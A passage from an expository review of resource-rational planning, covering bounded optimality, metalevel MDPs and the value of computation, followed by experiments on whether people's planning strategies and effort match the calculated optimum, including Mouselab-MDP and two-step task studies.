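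### From chess programs to psychology

Simon considered weighing an option's payoff against the effort of finding it, but set the idea aside in 1955. In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way. He later used the name "Type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility after allowing for the effort of deliberation.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) applies the idea to medicine. A computer in an intensive-care unit must decide whether to start a costly treatment for a patient with breathing trouble. A longer calculation gives a more precise probability that the patient has the condition, but the delay makes any answer less useful. The net value of calculating therefore rises at first and later falls, and the computer should act at the peak. The peak comes sooner if the patient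 gets worse faster, and a crude method that gives fairly good answers early can then be better than one that would eventually be more precise.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, asked what standard a real machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action without delay, which no program can do in a complex environment. A program can eventually work out the best action, but in chess it might take 10^50 times too long. A third kind of agent would choose the best sequence of computations for each decision, but making that choice also takes computation, often more than solving the original problem.

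Their alternative is bounded optimality, which means running the best program that a given machine can run:

best program = argmax over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E)

A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine can run has higher average utility in the given environments. A bounded-optimal chess program for a particular computer has the best expected results under tournament conditions, even if it plays some bad moves. A computer with limited memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one must be bounded-optimal, though it may be very hard to find.

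In the simplest case, an agent has several decision procedures and loses a fixed amount for each second it spends deciding. Russell and Subramanian proved that the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the time penalty. Suppose three procedures score 60, 80 and 90 points on average and take 1, 3 and 10 seconds. If the agent loses 2 points per second, their net scores are 58, 74 and 70, so the second is best. The slowest is best if the penalty is half a point per second, and the fastest is best if it is 15 points per second.

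*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turned this standard into a method for studying people. Lieder (2020) credits Russell and Subramanian's framework as the method's basis. A researcher makes assumptions about which mental operations people can perform and what resources each one uses, calculates the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. According to the abstract of *Resource-rational analysis*, infinitely many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, so researchers need some way to narrow them down, and starting from the best strategy provides one.

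### What a resource-rational planner maximizes

Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, score a planning strategy h in an environment E by

RR(h, E) = expected reward of the plan − c × expected number of computations

where c is the cost of one computation, in the same units as the reward. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, define a resource-rational strategy as the one with the highest score among those the agent's brain can carry out. This restriction matters because the best strategy for someone with a perfect memory may be impossible for everyone else. The score is also an average, so a resource-rational strategy can do badly on a particular problem.

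The cost c can represent effort, a fee or the other uses of a person's time. A fixed budget can also limit thinking, as when a player has one minute to move. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) treats these cases separately. With a fixed budget, the planner may use any computation that fits within what remains. When each computation has a cost, the planner should stop once further thinking costs more than it is likely to gain.

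### Planning as a metalevel MDP

Planning involves a sequence of choices about what to think about, so researchers can model it with the same mathematics they use for a sequence of actions. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) models it as a metalevel Markov decision process (metalevel MDP). The table shows how this differs from an ordinary MDP for choosing a route.

| Part | Ordinary MDP | Metalevel MDP |
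|---|---|---|
| States | Where the traveller is | What the planner has worked out so far, known as the belief state |
| Actions | Roads the traveller can take | Computations, such as estimating the delay on a road, and the action of stopping |
| Transitions | Where each road leads | How likely each result of a computation is, and how it changes the belief state |
| Rewards | Gains and losses on the way | A loss of c for each computation and, on stopping, the expected value of the plan that now looks best |

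Transitions in a metalevel MDP involve chance even when the outside world is completely predictable, because the planner doesn't know the result of a computation until it finishes. The planner receives no reward from the world while it is thinking. When it stops thinking, it follows the plan with the highest expected value given what it has worked out.

A policy for a metalevel MDP is a planning strategy, because it specifies which computation to perform next in every belief state. Breadth-first search, best-first search and satisficing are all such policies, so researchers can compare them with one another and with the best possible policy.

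### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is how much better off the planner expects to be if it carries out the computation instead of stopping. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, write it as

VOC(b, x) = Q(b, x) − Q(b, stop)

Here b is the belief state and Q(b, x) is the expected total reward, after all costs, from performing computation x and then continuing optimally. The best policy chooses the computation with the highest VOC and stops when none has a positive VOC.

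The difficulty is that "continuing in the best way" depends on every computation that might follow. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, avoided this by treating each computation as if it were the last:

VOC₁(b, x) = expected value of stopping after x − value of stopping now − c

A small example shows how this one-step rule can fail. Option A pays 6 for sure. Option B pays the sum of two amounts, each equally likely to be +5 or −5. The planner can work out each amount at a cost of c, as a chess player can work out a position several moves ahead.

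Without further thought, B has an expected value of 0, so the planner would take A. Working out one amount changes B's expected value to 5 or −5. Both are less than A's value of 6, so this computation can't change the choice, and its one-step value is 6 − 6 − c = −c. A planner using the one-step rule therefore stops immediately, however small c is.

We can find the best policy by working backwards:

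1. If the first amount is −5, B can pay 0 at most. The planner should stop and take A.
2. If the first amount is +5, B will pay either 10 or 0. Working out the second amount lets the planner take 10 half the time and 6 otherwise, an average of 8. This is a gain of 2 − c over stopping.
3. At the start, the first computation costs c and has a one-in-two chance of leading to that gain. Its value is −c + ½(2 − c) = 1 − 1.5c.

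Planning therefore pays when c is below 2/3. The next table shows the average gain over taking A immediately.

| Strategy | Gain | c = 0.1 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always work out both amounts | 1 − 2c | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Work out the second only after +5 | 1 − 1.5c | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Even when planning is worthwhile on average, the planner still chooses A three times in four and ends up with 6 minus the cost of thinking. When c is 0.8, the best policy is to take A without looking, although B would be worth 10 a quarter of the time. If the planner already had the information needed to work out that B was worth 10, taking A departs from expected-utility maximization. It is still resource-rational, because checking would have cost more on average than it gained.

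*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives a more realistic example of the same problem, in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and leaving people in a city that is badly hit costs 20. Each city initially has a 10% chance of serious damage, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager would evacuate. If a computer simulation shows no serious damage, the chance falls to 5%, and staying has an expected cost of 1, the same as evacuating. One simulation therefore has no value under the one-step rule. But a second reassuring simulation would lower the chance to about 3.3%, making staying the better choice.

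Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy continues whenever the one-step rule does, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. The rule is exactly right when each further computation helps less than the one before, which isn't the case in either example. Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the rule's assumption doesn't hold in general, but their program for the board game Othello, which used the rule, soundly beat an alpha-beta program with the same evaluation function while expanding far fewer nodes.

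The amount of thinking that can be worthwhile is also limited. Hay and colleagues showed that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is how much the planner would gain from learning everything for free. In the example with options A and B, this value is 1, so when c is 0.4 the limit is an average of 2.5 computations, and the best policy uses an average of 1.5.

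### How pruning and satisficing follow from the cost of thinking

In the example, the best policy prunes option B by dropping it after finding −5, without working out the second amount. Huys and colleagues assumed pruning in their model, but here it follows from the payoffs and the cost of thinking.

Dropping B is safe here because B can no longer beat A. But a resource-rational planner will also drop a branch that might turn out better. Suppose the second amount is +12 or −12, and the planner has to work out the amounts in order. After −5, B could still total 7, which is 1 more than A. The chance of that is one in two, so checking gains 0.5 points on average. The planner should check if c is 0.4 and drop the branch if c is 0.6.

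Resource-rational pruning depends on what might lie beyond a loss and how much thinking it takes to find out. The volunteers in the six-box task showed no sign of adjusting their pruning in this way.

The same calculation determines which amount to work out first. If the planner could start with the larger amount, finding +12 would make B worth at least 7, and finding −12 would rule B out. One computation would be enough to decide, for an average gain of 3 − c. When c is 0.6, that is 2.4, compared with 1.85 for working out the amounts in order. Starting with the later step is better here because that step affects the decision more.

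Satisficing can also emerge from calculating how much planning is worthwhile. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues worked out the best strategy for planning three-step routes where each location hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points and each look used up 1 point. In simulations, the strategy always looked next at a location on one of the currently most promising routes, as best-first search does. The total needed to stop planning also fell as more locations were examined. This resembles Simon's falling aspiration level, but here the total fell because fewer discoveries remained that could improve the plan.

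### Measuring the cost by departure from a default

Counting computations requires an assumption about what a single computation is. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, used a measure from information theory that doesn't depend on the method of search. It compares a plan with a default policy, which is how the agent would act without planning. The cost is

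C = Σ over states Σ over actions p(a) × log₂[ p(a) / q(a) ]

where p(a) is the probability of taking action a under the plan and q(a) is its probability under the default. The sum over actions is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with this logarithm its unit is the bit. If the default is to go left or right with equal chance, a plan that always goes left costs 1 bit. A plan that goes left 75% of the time costs only about 0.19 bits.

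Suppose going left is worth 10 points, going right is worth 8, and each bit costs 2 points:

| Plan | Average reward | Planning cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 50% of the time (the default) | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Left 67% of the time | 9.33 | 0.16 | 9.17 |
| Always left | 10.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

The best plan favours the better action but does not always choose it. If going right were worth nothing, the best plan would go left about 97% of the time. This theory predicts that people will often make minor mistakes but seldom serious ones. When the cost of thinking depends on the number of computations, a planner either examines a branch or ignores it, so it can miss a very large gain in a branch it ignored.

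The theories also differ in how they spread planning over time. Ho and colleagues subtract the information cost inside a version of Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over plans [ Σ p(a | s) Q(s, a) − λC ]

Here λ is the penalty per bit, and Q includes the penalty for planning that the agent will do later. A traveller packing for a flight can therefore wait until they reach the airport to plan their route through it. In a grid of four connected rooms, the best partial plans were most detailed at the doorways on the way to the goal and at the squares the agent would reach soonest.

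To test these predictions, Ho and colleagues timed 50 people as they solved 50 mazes. People took longer to make their first move in mazes where the theory gave a higher planning cost at the start. This planning cost explained 12% of the variation between mazes, while the number of states that A* search would consider explained only 0.3%. This is evidence that A* doesn't explain the delays, but 12% is a small share, and people might have used another kind of search.

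The measure also leaves out the work of finding a plan. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then makes their usual move has not departed from the default, so the measured cost is zero. The measure may capture the effort of overriding a habit better than the effort of searching.

### Finding good strategies when the metalevel problem is large

A metalevel problem can be very large even when the planning problem is small. Callaway, Gul and colleagues studied trees in which each location hides +1 or −1. With three moves, the tree has only 8 routes but 15 locations. Each location can be unknown, +1 or −1, which gives 3^15, or about 14 million, belief states. A tree with four moves has 31 locations and about 6 × 10^14 belief states. Callaway, Gul and colleagues used dynamic programming to find the best policy for two and three moves, but estimated that larger trees would take much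 longer than six hours.

One approximation is the "blinkered" policy of Hay and colleagues, which allows for any number of further computations but only about one option at a time. It is optimal in the example with options A and B, because both unknown amounts belong to B. It doesn't apply directly to most planning problems, where one location can lie on several routes.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues instead had a program learn to estimate the value of a computation:

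VOC ≈ w₁ × VOI₁ + w₂ × VPI + w₃ × VPI_sub − w₄ × c

VOI₁ is the benefit of doing one computation and then stopping, and VPI is the value of perfect information. The true benefit of a computation usually lies between the two. VPI_sub is the value of learning only the facts relevant to the plans the computation is about. The first three weights, which apply to these three values, add up to 1. The program tries different weights on simulated problems and keeps those that earn the most after subtracting costs.

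In the example with options A and B, VOI₁ is 0 at the start and VPI is 1. If the program puts all the weight on VPI and sets w₄ to 1.5, its estimate is 1 − 1.5c, which is exactly right. After −5, VPI falls to 0 and the program stops. After +5, VPI rises to 2 and the program continues if it was worth starting. These weights therefore reproduce the best policy, although the program never calculates every possible sequence of computations.

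On trees with two and three moves, the learned policy earned 98.4% as much as the best policy. Across trees with two to six moves, it earned 0.39 points per move after computation costs, compared with 0.31 for the one-step rule. Working out every location lost 1.74 points per move, because many computations cost more points than they gained.

Most of the work of choosing a strategy happens during learning, so the choice itself can be quick. In the tornado problem, the program took about 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose a simulation, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Horvitz noted that a system has to limit its reasoning about reasoning by some simpler rule, or that reasoning could go on forever.

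The running time of the learning method above grows exponentially with the number of locations. Consul and colleagues reduced it by splitting the metalevel problem into two much smaller parts, with one policy choosing a destination and another planning the route there. The planner can switch destinations if the chosen one starts to look worse than the next best. But because the first policy considers only the value of each destination, the planner may overlook a modest destination with an excellent route. This risk was lower in their main test environment, where rewards varied most at the destinations.

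Even a good approximation depends on an accurate description of the planner. Callaway, Gul and colleagues assume that the planner knows which computations it can perform, what each might reveal and how much each costs, which they acknowledge is a limitation. If those assumptions are wrong, the strategy the method finds may not suit the actual planner.

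## Do people's planning strategies match the calculated optimum?

To compare a person's planning with the best metalevel policy, researchers need to know what the person thought about and in what order. They can infer little of this from the person's final choices, because even in one three-move problem with only eight possible routes, a planner can examine the locations in more than 2.7 billion different sequences. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues therefore designed Mouselab-MDP, a task in which people must click on a future state to find out what it is worth.

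### Turning thoughts into clicks

The player steers a cartoon spider through a web of circles. In the basic version, each circle hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, which the player can uncover with a click. Each click stands for a node expansion. The player can stop clicking and move the spider at any time, and earns the total of the points along its route.

In the first study, each click deducted 1 point. Four experiments followed, with 777 people in all. In the spider versions, each click brought a three-second delay instead of a deduction. Some people mind waiting more than others, so the researchers estimated a cost per click for each person and calculated the best strategy for that cost.

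They compared this optimal model with 48 heuristic models. Each heuristic model searched breadth-first, depth-first or best-first, and used any combination of four ways to limit planning:

- stop once a route looks good enough (satisficing)
- stop once the best route is far enough ahead of the second best
- prune routes that look bad
- ignore circles beyond a certain depth

The researchers also tested random clicking and Russell and Wefald's one-step rule. They judged every model on trials they had not used to fit it. All the models allowed for some random clicks, so a person may not plan optimally even if the optimal model fits them best.

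### Where to look and when to stop

In the first experiment, 95 people each solved 25 webs. They could click only on circles next to the start or next to one they had already uncovered. On average, they earned 0.92 points less per web than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking.

The best strategy for these webs is close to best-first search, which explores a route with the highest expected total. People's clicks did this 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The optimal strategy departs from best-first search when the penalty for each click is small. The planner can then keep looking for an exceptional route, and an unexplored route is more likely to be exceptional than one that already looks fairly good. As expected, people who clicked more followed best-first search less closely (a correlation of −0.48,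 or −0.35 after allowing for a similar pattern in random clicking).

People were further from the optimum in deciding when to stop. Suppose the best route is worth 10 and a rival route has one hidden circle. If the rival's total so far is 5, the circle will raise it to 15 a quarter of the time, so looking gains 1.25 points on average. If the rival's total is −5, the circle can't make it the better route, so looking gains nothing. If the best route were worth 0 and the rival −5, looking would again gain 1.25 points on average, so the gap between the routes matters more than the best route's value.

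People responded to the gap, but only about a third as strongly as the optimal strategy does (1.68 against 4.64 on a standardized scale). Their response to the value of the best route was close to optimal (0.82 against 0.99).

The optimal model fitted 45 people best, a version of best-first search fitted 41, and other models fitted 9. Best-first search earned almost as much as the optimal strategy on these webs, so the experiment can't show whether people adapt their strategy or always search this way.

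### Changing the order of search

The second experiment tested this with 298 people and webs made of four separate five-step routes. The researchers varied where the large gains and losses could be:

| Location of large amounts | Efficient strategy | Similar search method |
|---|---|---|
| First circle of each route | Check the first circle of each route | Breadth-first |
| Any circle | Continue with whichever route looks best | Best-first |
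| Last circle of each route | Follow one route to its end, then try another if it ends badly | Depth-first |

Each search method was close to optimal for one kind of web and did worse on the others. People changed how they clicked to suit the web. When the large amounts came last, for example, they clicked past small losses to reach them. The optimal model predicted people's clicks best when the large amounts came first or last. When the large amounts could be anywhere, a best-first model that stopped once one route was far enough ahead predicted clicks clearly better than the optimal model did.

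The instructions had described where the largest amounts could be, and people had to pass a quiz on this. The result shows that people can use this information, but not that they would discover it on their own. The small losses were only 1 point, so clicking past them doesn't contradict the evidence that people prune after large losses.

In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any circle at any time. In one version, the amounts tripled with each step, from 1 or 2 points to 3 or 6 and then 9 or 18. A gain of 18 at the end of a route guarantees a total of at least 10, so it makes sense to look there first, and people usually did. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues had found the same in their earlier study, where 95.0% of first clicks were on a final circle when the largest amounts were there, compared with 0.3% when the largest amounts were near the start.

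People also looked forwards when they had no reason to. In the version where every step had the same possible amounts, 92.4% of their clicks were on a circle that came right after one they had already uncovered, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy. This habit did little harm, because a planner that only searches forwards does nearly as well as the optimal one on these webs. Adding a preference for forward search improved the models' predictions considerably, but the optimal model predicted clicks best in all three versions with or without this preference.

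The researchers suggest two reasons for the preference. In everyday life, people often can't tell which situations they could reach until they have imagined the steps in between. Simulating what an action leads to is also easier than working out what could have led to a given result. The experiments tested neither explanation.

The fourth experiment used a road trip instead of the spider. In it, 93 people played travel agents and looked for a cheap route between two cities on a map of eleven, where a night's hotel was $25, $35, $50 or $100. They had to type a city's name to see its price. The optimal model again predicted their searches best, but only with the preference for forward search added. Without that preference, breadth-first search predicted them better than the optimal model did. People broke the forward order in 7.2% of searches, and were more likely to do so when it was more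 useful.

In seven of the eight environments across the four experiments, the optimal model predicted people's planning better than any heuristic model. Its stopping rule was more sophisticated, taking into account everything the hidden circles might contain. When the researchers gave the heuristic models similar rules, those models' predictions improved substantially but were still worse than the optimal model's in all but two environments. The one-step rule generally earned few points and predicted people's clicks poorly, so people are unlikely to be using it to get close to the optimum.

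### How much people lose

In the first study, the 51 people that Callaway, Lieder and colleagues analysed earned an average of 6.54 points per problem, about 70% of the optimal strategy's 9.33. In 98.6% of trials they took the best route given what they had uncovered, so they lost points mainly through their planning rather than their final choice of route.

About 45% of participants' planning decisions were suboptimal, but together their decisions achieved 86.8% of the highest possible value of computation. Many of the mistakes must therefore have been small. Clicking on the wrong circle accounted for 65.5% of the mistakes, stopping too early for 28.3% and stopping too late for 6.3%. Individual participants achieved between 0% and 98.5% of the possible value.

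The optimal model was also far from predicting every click. On a measure of fit, it did 11.5% better than random clicking, while best-first search did 8.3% better. No model could have done very well, because many circles in these webs are interchangeable.

### Does clicking change how people plan?

A person who has to click and wait may plan differently from one who just thinks. The uncovered amounts also stay on the screen, so the player doesn't have to remember them. The researchers accepted that this was an important limitation but gave several reasons to trust the results. Similar clicking tasks have a long history in research on simpler choices, and other methods had also found signs of best-first search. They also argued that people who search forwards without needing to are probably bringing a habit from ordinary planning. This last argument is the strongest, but it supports only the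 forward preference, and people could still use a different stopping rule when they plan in their heads.

In *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking*, Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024) tried a less intrusive method. They arranged eleven locations at random around a circle, with arrows showing the possible moves, and revealed the points at a location only while a participant looked at it. The 28 participants had 15 seconds per problem and had to remember what they had seen. They chose the best route 63% of the time and earned 75% of the possible points. Always taking the best immediate reward would have earned 73%, so planning ahead gained them little.

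Participants' eye movements partly fitted best-first search. Of these movements, 38% went from one location to another directly reachable from it, and 17% went to an alternative to the location just viewed. But a low point value at a location made participants only slightly more likely to abandon that route, and the points earlier on the route had no detectable effect, although best-first search takes them into account.

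The effect of losses was also roughly linear, whereas the standard pruning model predicts a sharp change at large losses. The largest loss was only 8 points, the same size as the largest gain, so this is a weak test of what people do after an exceptional loss. People became gradually less likely to continue as they went deeper, but models of limited lookahead usually assume a fixed cutoff. These results suggest the close match with the optimum in the clicking task depends partly on how much the task helps people.

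### Learning how much to plan

Finding the best strategy takes a lot of computation, so people need an easier way to approach it. One possibility is trial and error. He, Jain and Lieder (2022) tested this in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* by varying the stakes and the fee per click over 35 trials. With high stakes, each circle had a one-in-five chance of hiding a 1,000-point loss. With low stakes, no circle added or subtracted more than 6 points.

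| Stakes | Fee per click | Average clicks per trial | Change over the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5.58 | Rose |
| High | 1 | 5.69 | Rose |
| Low | 5 | 0.64 | Fell |
| Low | 1 | 2.59 | Fell |

People learned to plan more where the benefit of planning exceeded the fees, and less where it didn't. The fee made no clear difference with high stakes, when the possible losses were far larger than either fee. With low stakes and a fee of 5, the best strategy is never to click. A circle is equally likely to hold a gain or loss of 2, 4 or 6, so uncovering it can raise the expected total by at most 2 points. People came close to this strategy, but He and colleagues excluded 15 people who never clicked, some of whom may have been following it exactly.

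The learning model that fitted best adjusts the strategy directly after each trial:

w ← w + α Σ γ^(t−1) r(t) ∇ ln π(c(t) | b(t))

Here w is the set of weights that determines what the person tends to click on and when they stop. For each planning step t, r(t) is the reward or cost, and the last term is the change in the weights that would make the same step more likely. α is the learning rate, and γ reduces the influence of later steps. Steps that led to good results therefore become more likely on later trials, without the person having to calculate the value of a computation. Models of this kind fitted 137 of the 193 people better than models that learn the value of each click.

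Some people adjusted their planning in the wrong direction. In the group with low stakes and a low fee, these people had an average estimated learning rate of 0.025, compared with 0.006 for those who adapted well. They may have overreacted to single results and swung between planning too much and too little.

Many people don't seem to learn at all. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (He and Lieder, 2023) fitted 86 models to data from 382 people in this experiment and another like it. Direct adjustment of the strategy best explained the planning of about 41% of people, but a model without learning was best for 34%. Even among the 224 people whose planning had visibly changed, the model without learning was best for a quarter.

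### Pruning without a special rule

Sezener and colleagues applied the one-step rule to pruning after losses. Their planner starts with an uncertain stored value for each branch and can replace it with a better estimate by searching further. Searching means giving up the average reward the planner could otherwise earn in that time.

Suppose the best branch is worth 20, another has an estimated value of 10, and expanding the second would raise or lower its estimate by 30 with equal chance. Half the time the estimate would rise to 40, which is 20 more than the best branch, so expanding gains 10 on average. If the planner first finds a loss of 15 on the second branch, that branch's estimate falls to −5 and the average gain from further search falls to 2.5. After a loss of 70, no result could make the second branch the better one, so the planner drops it.

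In simulations of the six-box task, this planner pruned more often after larger losses and less often when it could search more of the tree. Like people, it also tended to miss the best sequence when that sequence contained a large loss. Huys and colleagues had explained the same choices by a reflex with a fixed stopping rate, so the choices don't show which account is right.

The two-move problems are harder for Sezener and colleagues' model to explain. These problems have only four possible sequences, and the simulated planner usually found the best one. People often missed it when it contained a large loss, even though checking all four would have taken little work. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people stop searching earlier than they have to, but a reflexive response to large losses would also explain the misses.

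The model also predicts that planning becomes shallower with practice, because stored values become more accurate. This fits the usual shift from planning to habit, but players of four-in-a-row searched deeper as they gained experience. Practice may have made each step of their search faster, whereas the model assumes a fixed time per step. Sezener and colleagues say direct experiments are still needed to show whether people plan this way.

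### A few long paths

A planner with limited time must also choose between examining many options briefly and exploring a few in depth. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote, 2022) studies this choice in an infinitely large tree. The planner can examine a fixed number of locations and must choose them all before seeing any results. It then takes the route with the highest expected total reward, counting unexamined locations as zero.

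With six looks, and locations equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the options compare as follows:

| Locations examined | Average total of the best route |
|---|---|
| One route, six steps deep | 0 |
| Two routes, three steps deep | 0.94 |
| Six first steps | 0.97 |
| Two first steps, with two second steps after each | 1.19 |

Examining only one route is useless because the planner has nothing to compare it with. Among strategies that examine the same number of branches at every step, examining two was best under most conditions.

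With many more looks, branching even two ways at each step uses them up too quickly. A thousand looks then reach only nine steps deep, so the best route found can't be worth more than 9. The better of two separate 500-step routes would be worth about 12.6 on average. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that, in most conditions, following two long routes earns only about 20% less than the best strategy they considered. Examining many first steps was better when good locations were rare and looks were few, or when later rewards counted for much less than early ones.

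This may help explain, along with limited memory, why de Groot's chess players followed narrow lines of moves. But the calculation assumes that rewards keep adding up along a route, which favours depth, whereas in chess only the result counts. The planner also can't react to what it finds, unlike people in the clicking task. In an earlier version of the paper, Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021) expected deep search to remain close to optimal if the planner could react, but they suggested in one place that feedback would favour depth even more and in another that it would favour breadth.

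## Do people think harder when more is at stake?

Resource-rational analysis assumes that people weigh the benefit of thinking against the effort it takes. It predicts that they will plan more when the stakes are higher, but only if planning improves the choice. Suppose planning adds 0.5 points to the expected payoff, but the effort is as unpleasant as losing 1 point, so planning is not worthwhile. If every payoff becomes five times as large, planning adds 2.5 points for the same effort and becomes worthwhile. If planning does not improve the choice, it adds nothing however large the payoffs are.

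In the experiment by He and colleagues, people clicked more when the stakes were high, but much of what they saved by not planning was a visible fee. The studies in this section mostly concern planning that takes only time and mental effort.

### The two-step task

Much of the evidence comes from versions of the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In a common version, the player chooses between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. There, the player chooses between two aliens, each with some chance of giving treasure. These chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

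As in Keramati and colleagues' task, rare outcomes distinguish model-based from model-free choice. Suppose a player takes ship A, lands on the planet it rarely visits, and finds treasure. A model-free player takes ship A again, while a model-based player switches to ship B, which is more likely to reach that planet.

| Last flight | Treasure? | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|
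| Usual planet | Yes | Same ship | Same ship |
| Usual planet | No | Other ship | Other ship |
| Unusual planet | Yes | Same ship | Other ship |
| Unusual planet | No | Other ship | Same ship |

People's choices show a mixture of the two patterns. Researchers measure the mixture by fitting

Q(a) = w × Q_model-based(a) + (1 − w) × Q_model-free(a)

where w is 1 for a player who always plans and 0 for one who relies entirely on stored values.

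### A task where planning pays

The original task is a poor test of the prediction because planning more barely increases a player's earnings. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed this in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* by simulating players with different values of w.

The best alien on one planet is, on average, about 13 percentage points more likely to give treasure than the best alien on the other. The right ship reaches the better planet 70% of the time and the wrong ship does so 30% of the time, so choosing the right ship raises the chance of treasure by only about 0.4 × 13, or roughly 5 percentage points. Model-free players already get part of this benefit because they learn which ship has been leading to treasure.

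Kool and colleagues identified five features of the task that reduce the benefit of planning: the aliens' chances of giving a reward are too similar, those chances change too slowly, ships sometimes go to the wrong planet, the second choice makes the first less important, and a single win or loss reveals little about an alien. In simulations, changing one feature at a time made little difference, but changing all five made the relationship between planning and reward about 230 times stronger.

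In the redesigned task, each ship always flies to the same planet, where a single alien gives between −4 and 5 points. The ships come in two pairs, each with one ship for each planet, and the computer decides which pair the player can use on each trial. A player who finds a generous alien using the first pair can work out which ship in the second pair leads to the same planet. A model-free player can't, because they store a separate value for each ship. If the aliens' payoffs are spread evenly over the range, the better ship is worth 3 points more than the other on average.

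Kool and colleagues then analysed data from 381 people, each of whom played one version:

| Measure | Original task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between w and reward | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Predicted points per trial with no planning | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Predicted points per trial with full planning | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| Median w | 0.27 | 0.48 |

People planned more in the redesigned task, where planning increased their rewards. But that task also introduced negative payoffs and perfectly reliable ships, and Kool and colleagues acknowledge that such features might encourage planning whether or not it improves rewards. People also did some planning in the original task, where it gained them almost nothing. The researchers suggest that people may assume planning helps because it usually does in everyday life.

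Researchers also have to measure w indirectly, by inferring it from a fitted model, because simple counts of how often people repeat a choice in the redesigned task can't distinguish a purely model-free player from one who sometimes plans. When Kool and colleagues tested this method on simulated players, its estimates correlated at 0.68 with the true values.

### Multiplying the rewards by five

In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Kool, Gershman and Cushman varied the stakes within each task. Before each trial, the screen showed whether the points would count once or five times. If people simply try harder when the stakes are high, they should plan more on high-stakes trials in both tasks. If they also consider whether planning helps, they should do so only in the redesigned task, where it does.

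The results supported the second prediction. In the redesigned task, 98 people planned more when the stakes were high, with an effect size of 0.32 (the average change divided by how much the change varied between people). In the original task, the effect on another 100 people was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Their choices still became less random on high-stakes trials, which shows that they had noticed the stakes. The effect on randomness was 0.40 in both tasks.

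The increase in planning is hard to explain if people use whichever method has been more accurate. As Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) point out in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, multiplying the rewards doesn't make either method more accurate.

Patzelt, Kool and colleagues (2018), in *Incentives Boost Model-Based Control Across a Range of Severity*, repeated the redesigned task with 839 people and again found significantly more planning when the stakes were high. They also measured psychiatric symptoms and traits such as compulsiveness, anxiety and impulsiveness. People with higher scores on many of these measures planned less overall, but none of the measures predicted a failure to respond to the stakes.

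However, these stakes were high only compared with the other trials. Participants in Patzelt's experiment earned a performance bonus of $0.48 to $1.11 over 200 trials, on top of a $20 payment. The experiment shows that people respond to differences of a few cents at most, but we can't infer from it how much they would plan if a mistake cost them a month's wages.

### Coins, flames and shields

Other researchers have found a less consistent effect. Tashjian, Wise and Mobbs (2022), in *Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection*, ran three preregistered studies with 200 people each, again multiplying the payoffs by five on some trials. Everyone played two versions of a game. In one, they collected shields against a dragon's flames. In the other, depending on the study, they collected sacks for carrying coins, collected the coins themselves, or tried to avoid flames.

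| Study | Comparison with shields | Did higher stakes increase planning? | Effect of shields on planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sacks for carrying coins | No | 1.23 |
| 2 | Coins | Yes, mainly when collecting coins | 0.78 |
| 3 | Flames to avoid | No | 0.77 |

The values in the last column were calculated from the reported test statistics and use the same scale as the effect size of 0.32 above. Study 1 had half as many trials as the other two, which might have hidden an effect of stakes, but Study 3 was as long as Study 2 and also found no effect. Higher stakes did not improve performance in any study after allowing for the available payoffs.

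The kind of outcome affected planning much more than the size of the payoff did. People planned more to collect shields than to collect coins or avoid flames, although one shield cancelled one flame and so affected the score by the same amount. A resource-rational planner who cared only about points would have no reason to do this. Loss aversion might explain why people planned more for shields than for coins, but it would also predict extra planning to avoid flames directly. Tashjian and colleagues suggest that pursuing something good in a threatening situation encourages planning.

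### Making planning harder

The theory also predicts that people will plan less when planning takes more work but the rewards stay the same. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) tested this in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, using two kinds of trials. On easy trials, people chose among three spaceships that each led to a different planet. On hard trials, they first chose between two space stations that each led to two ships, so they had to think one step further ahead. The planets and their rewards were the same on both kinds of trials.

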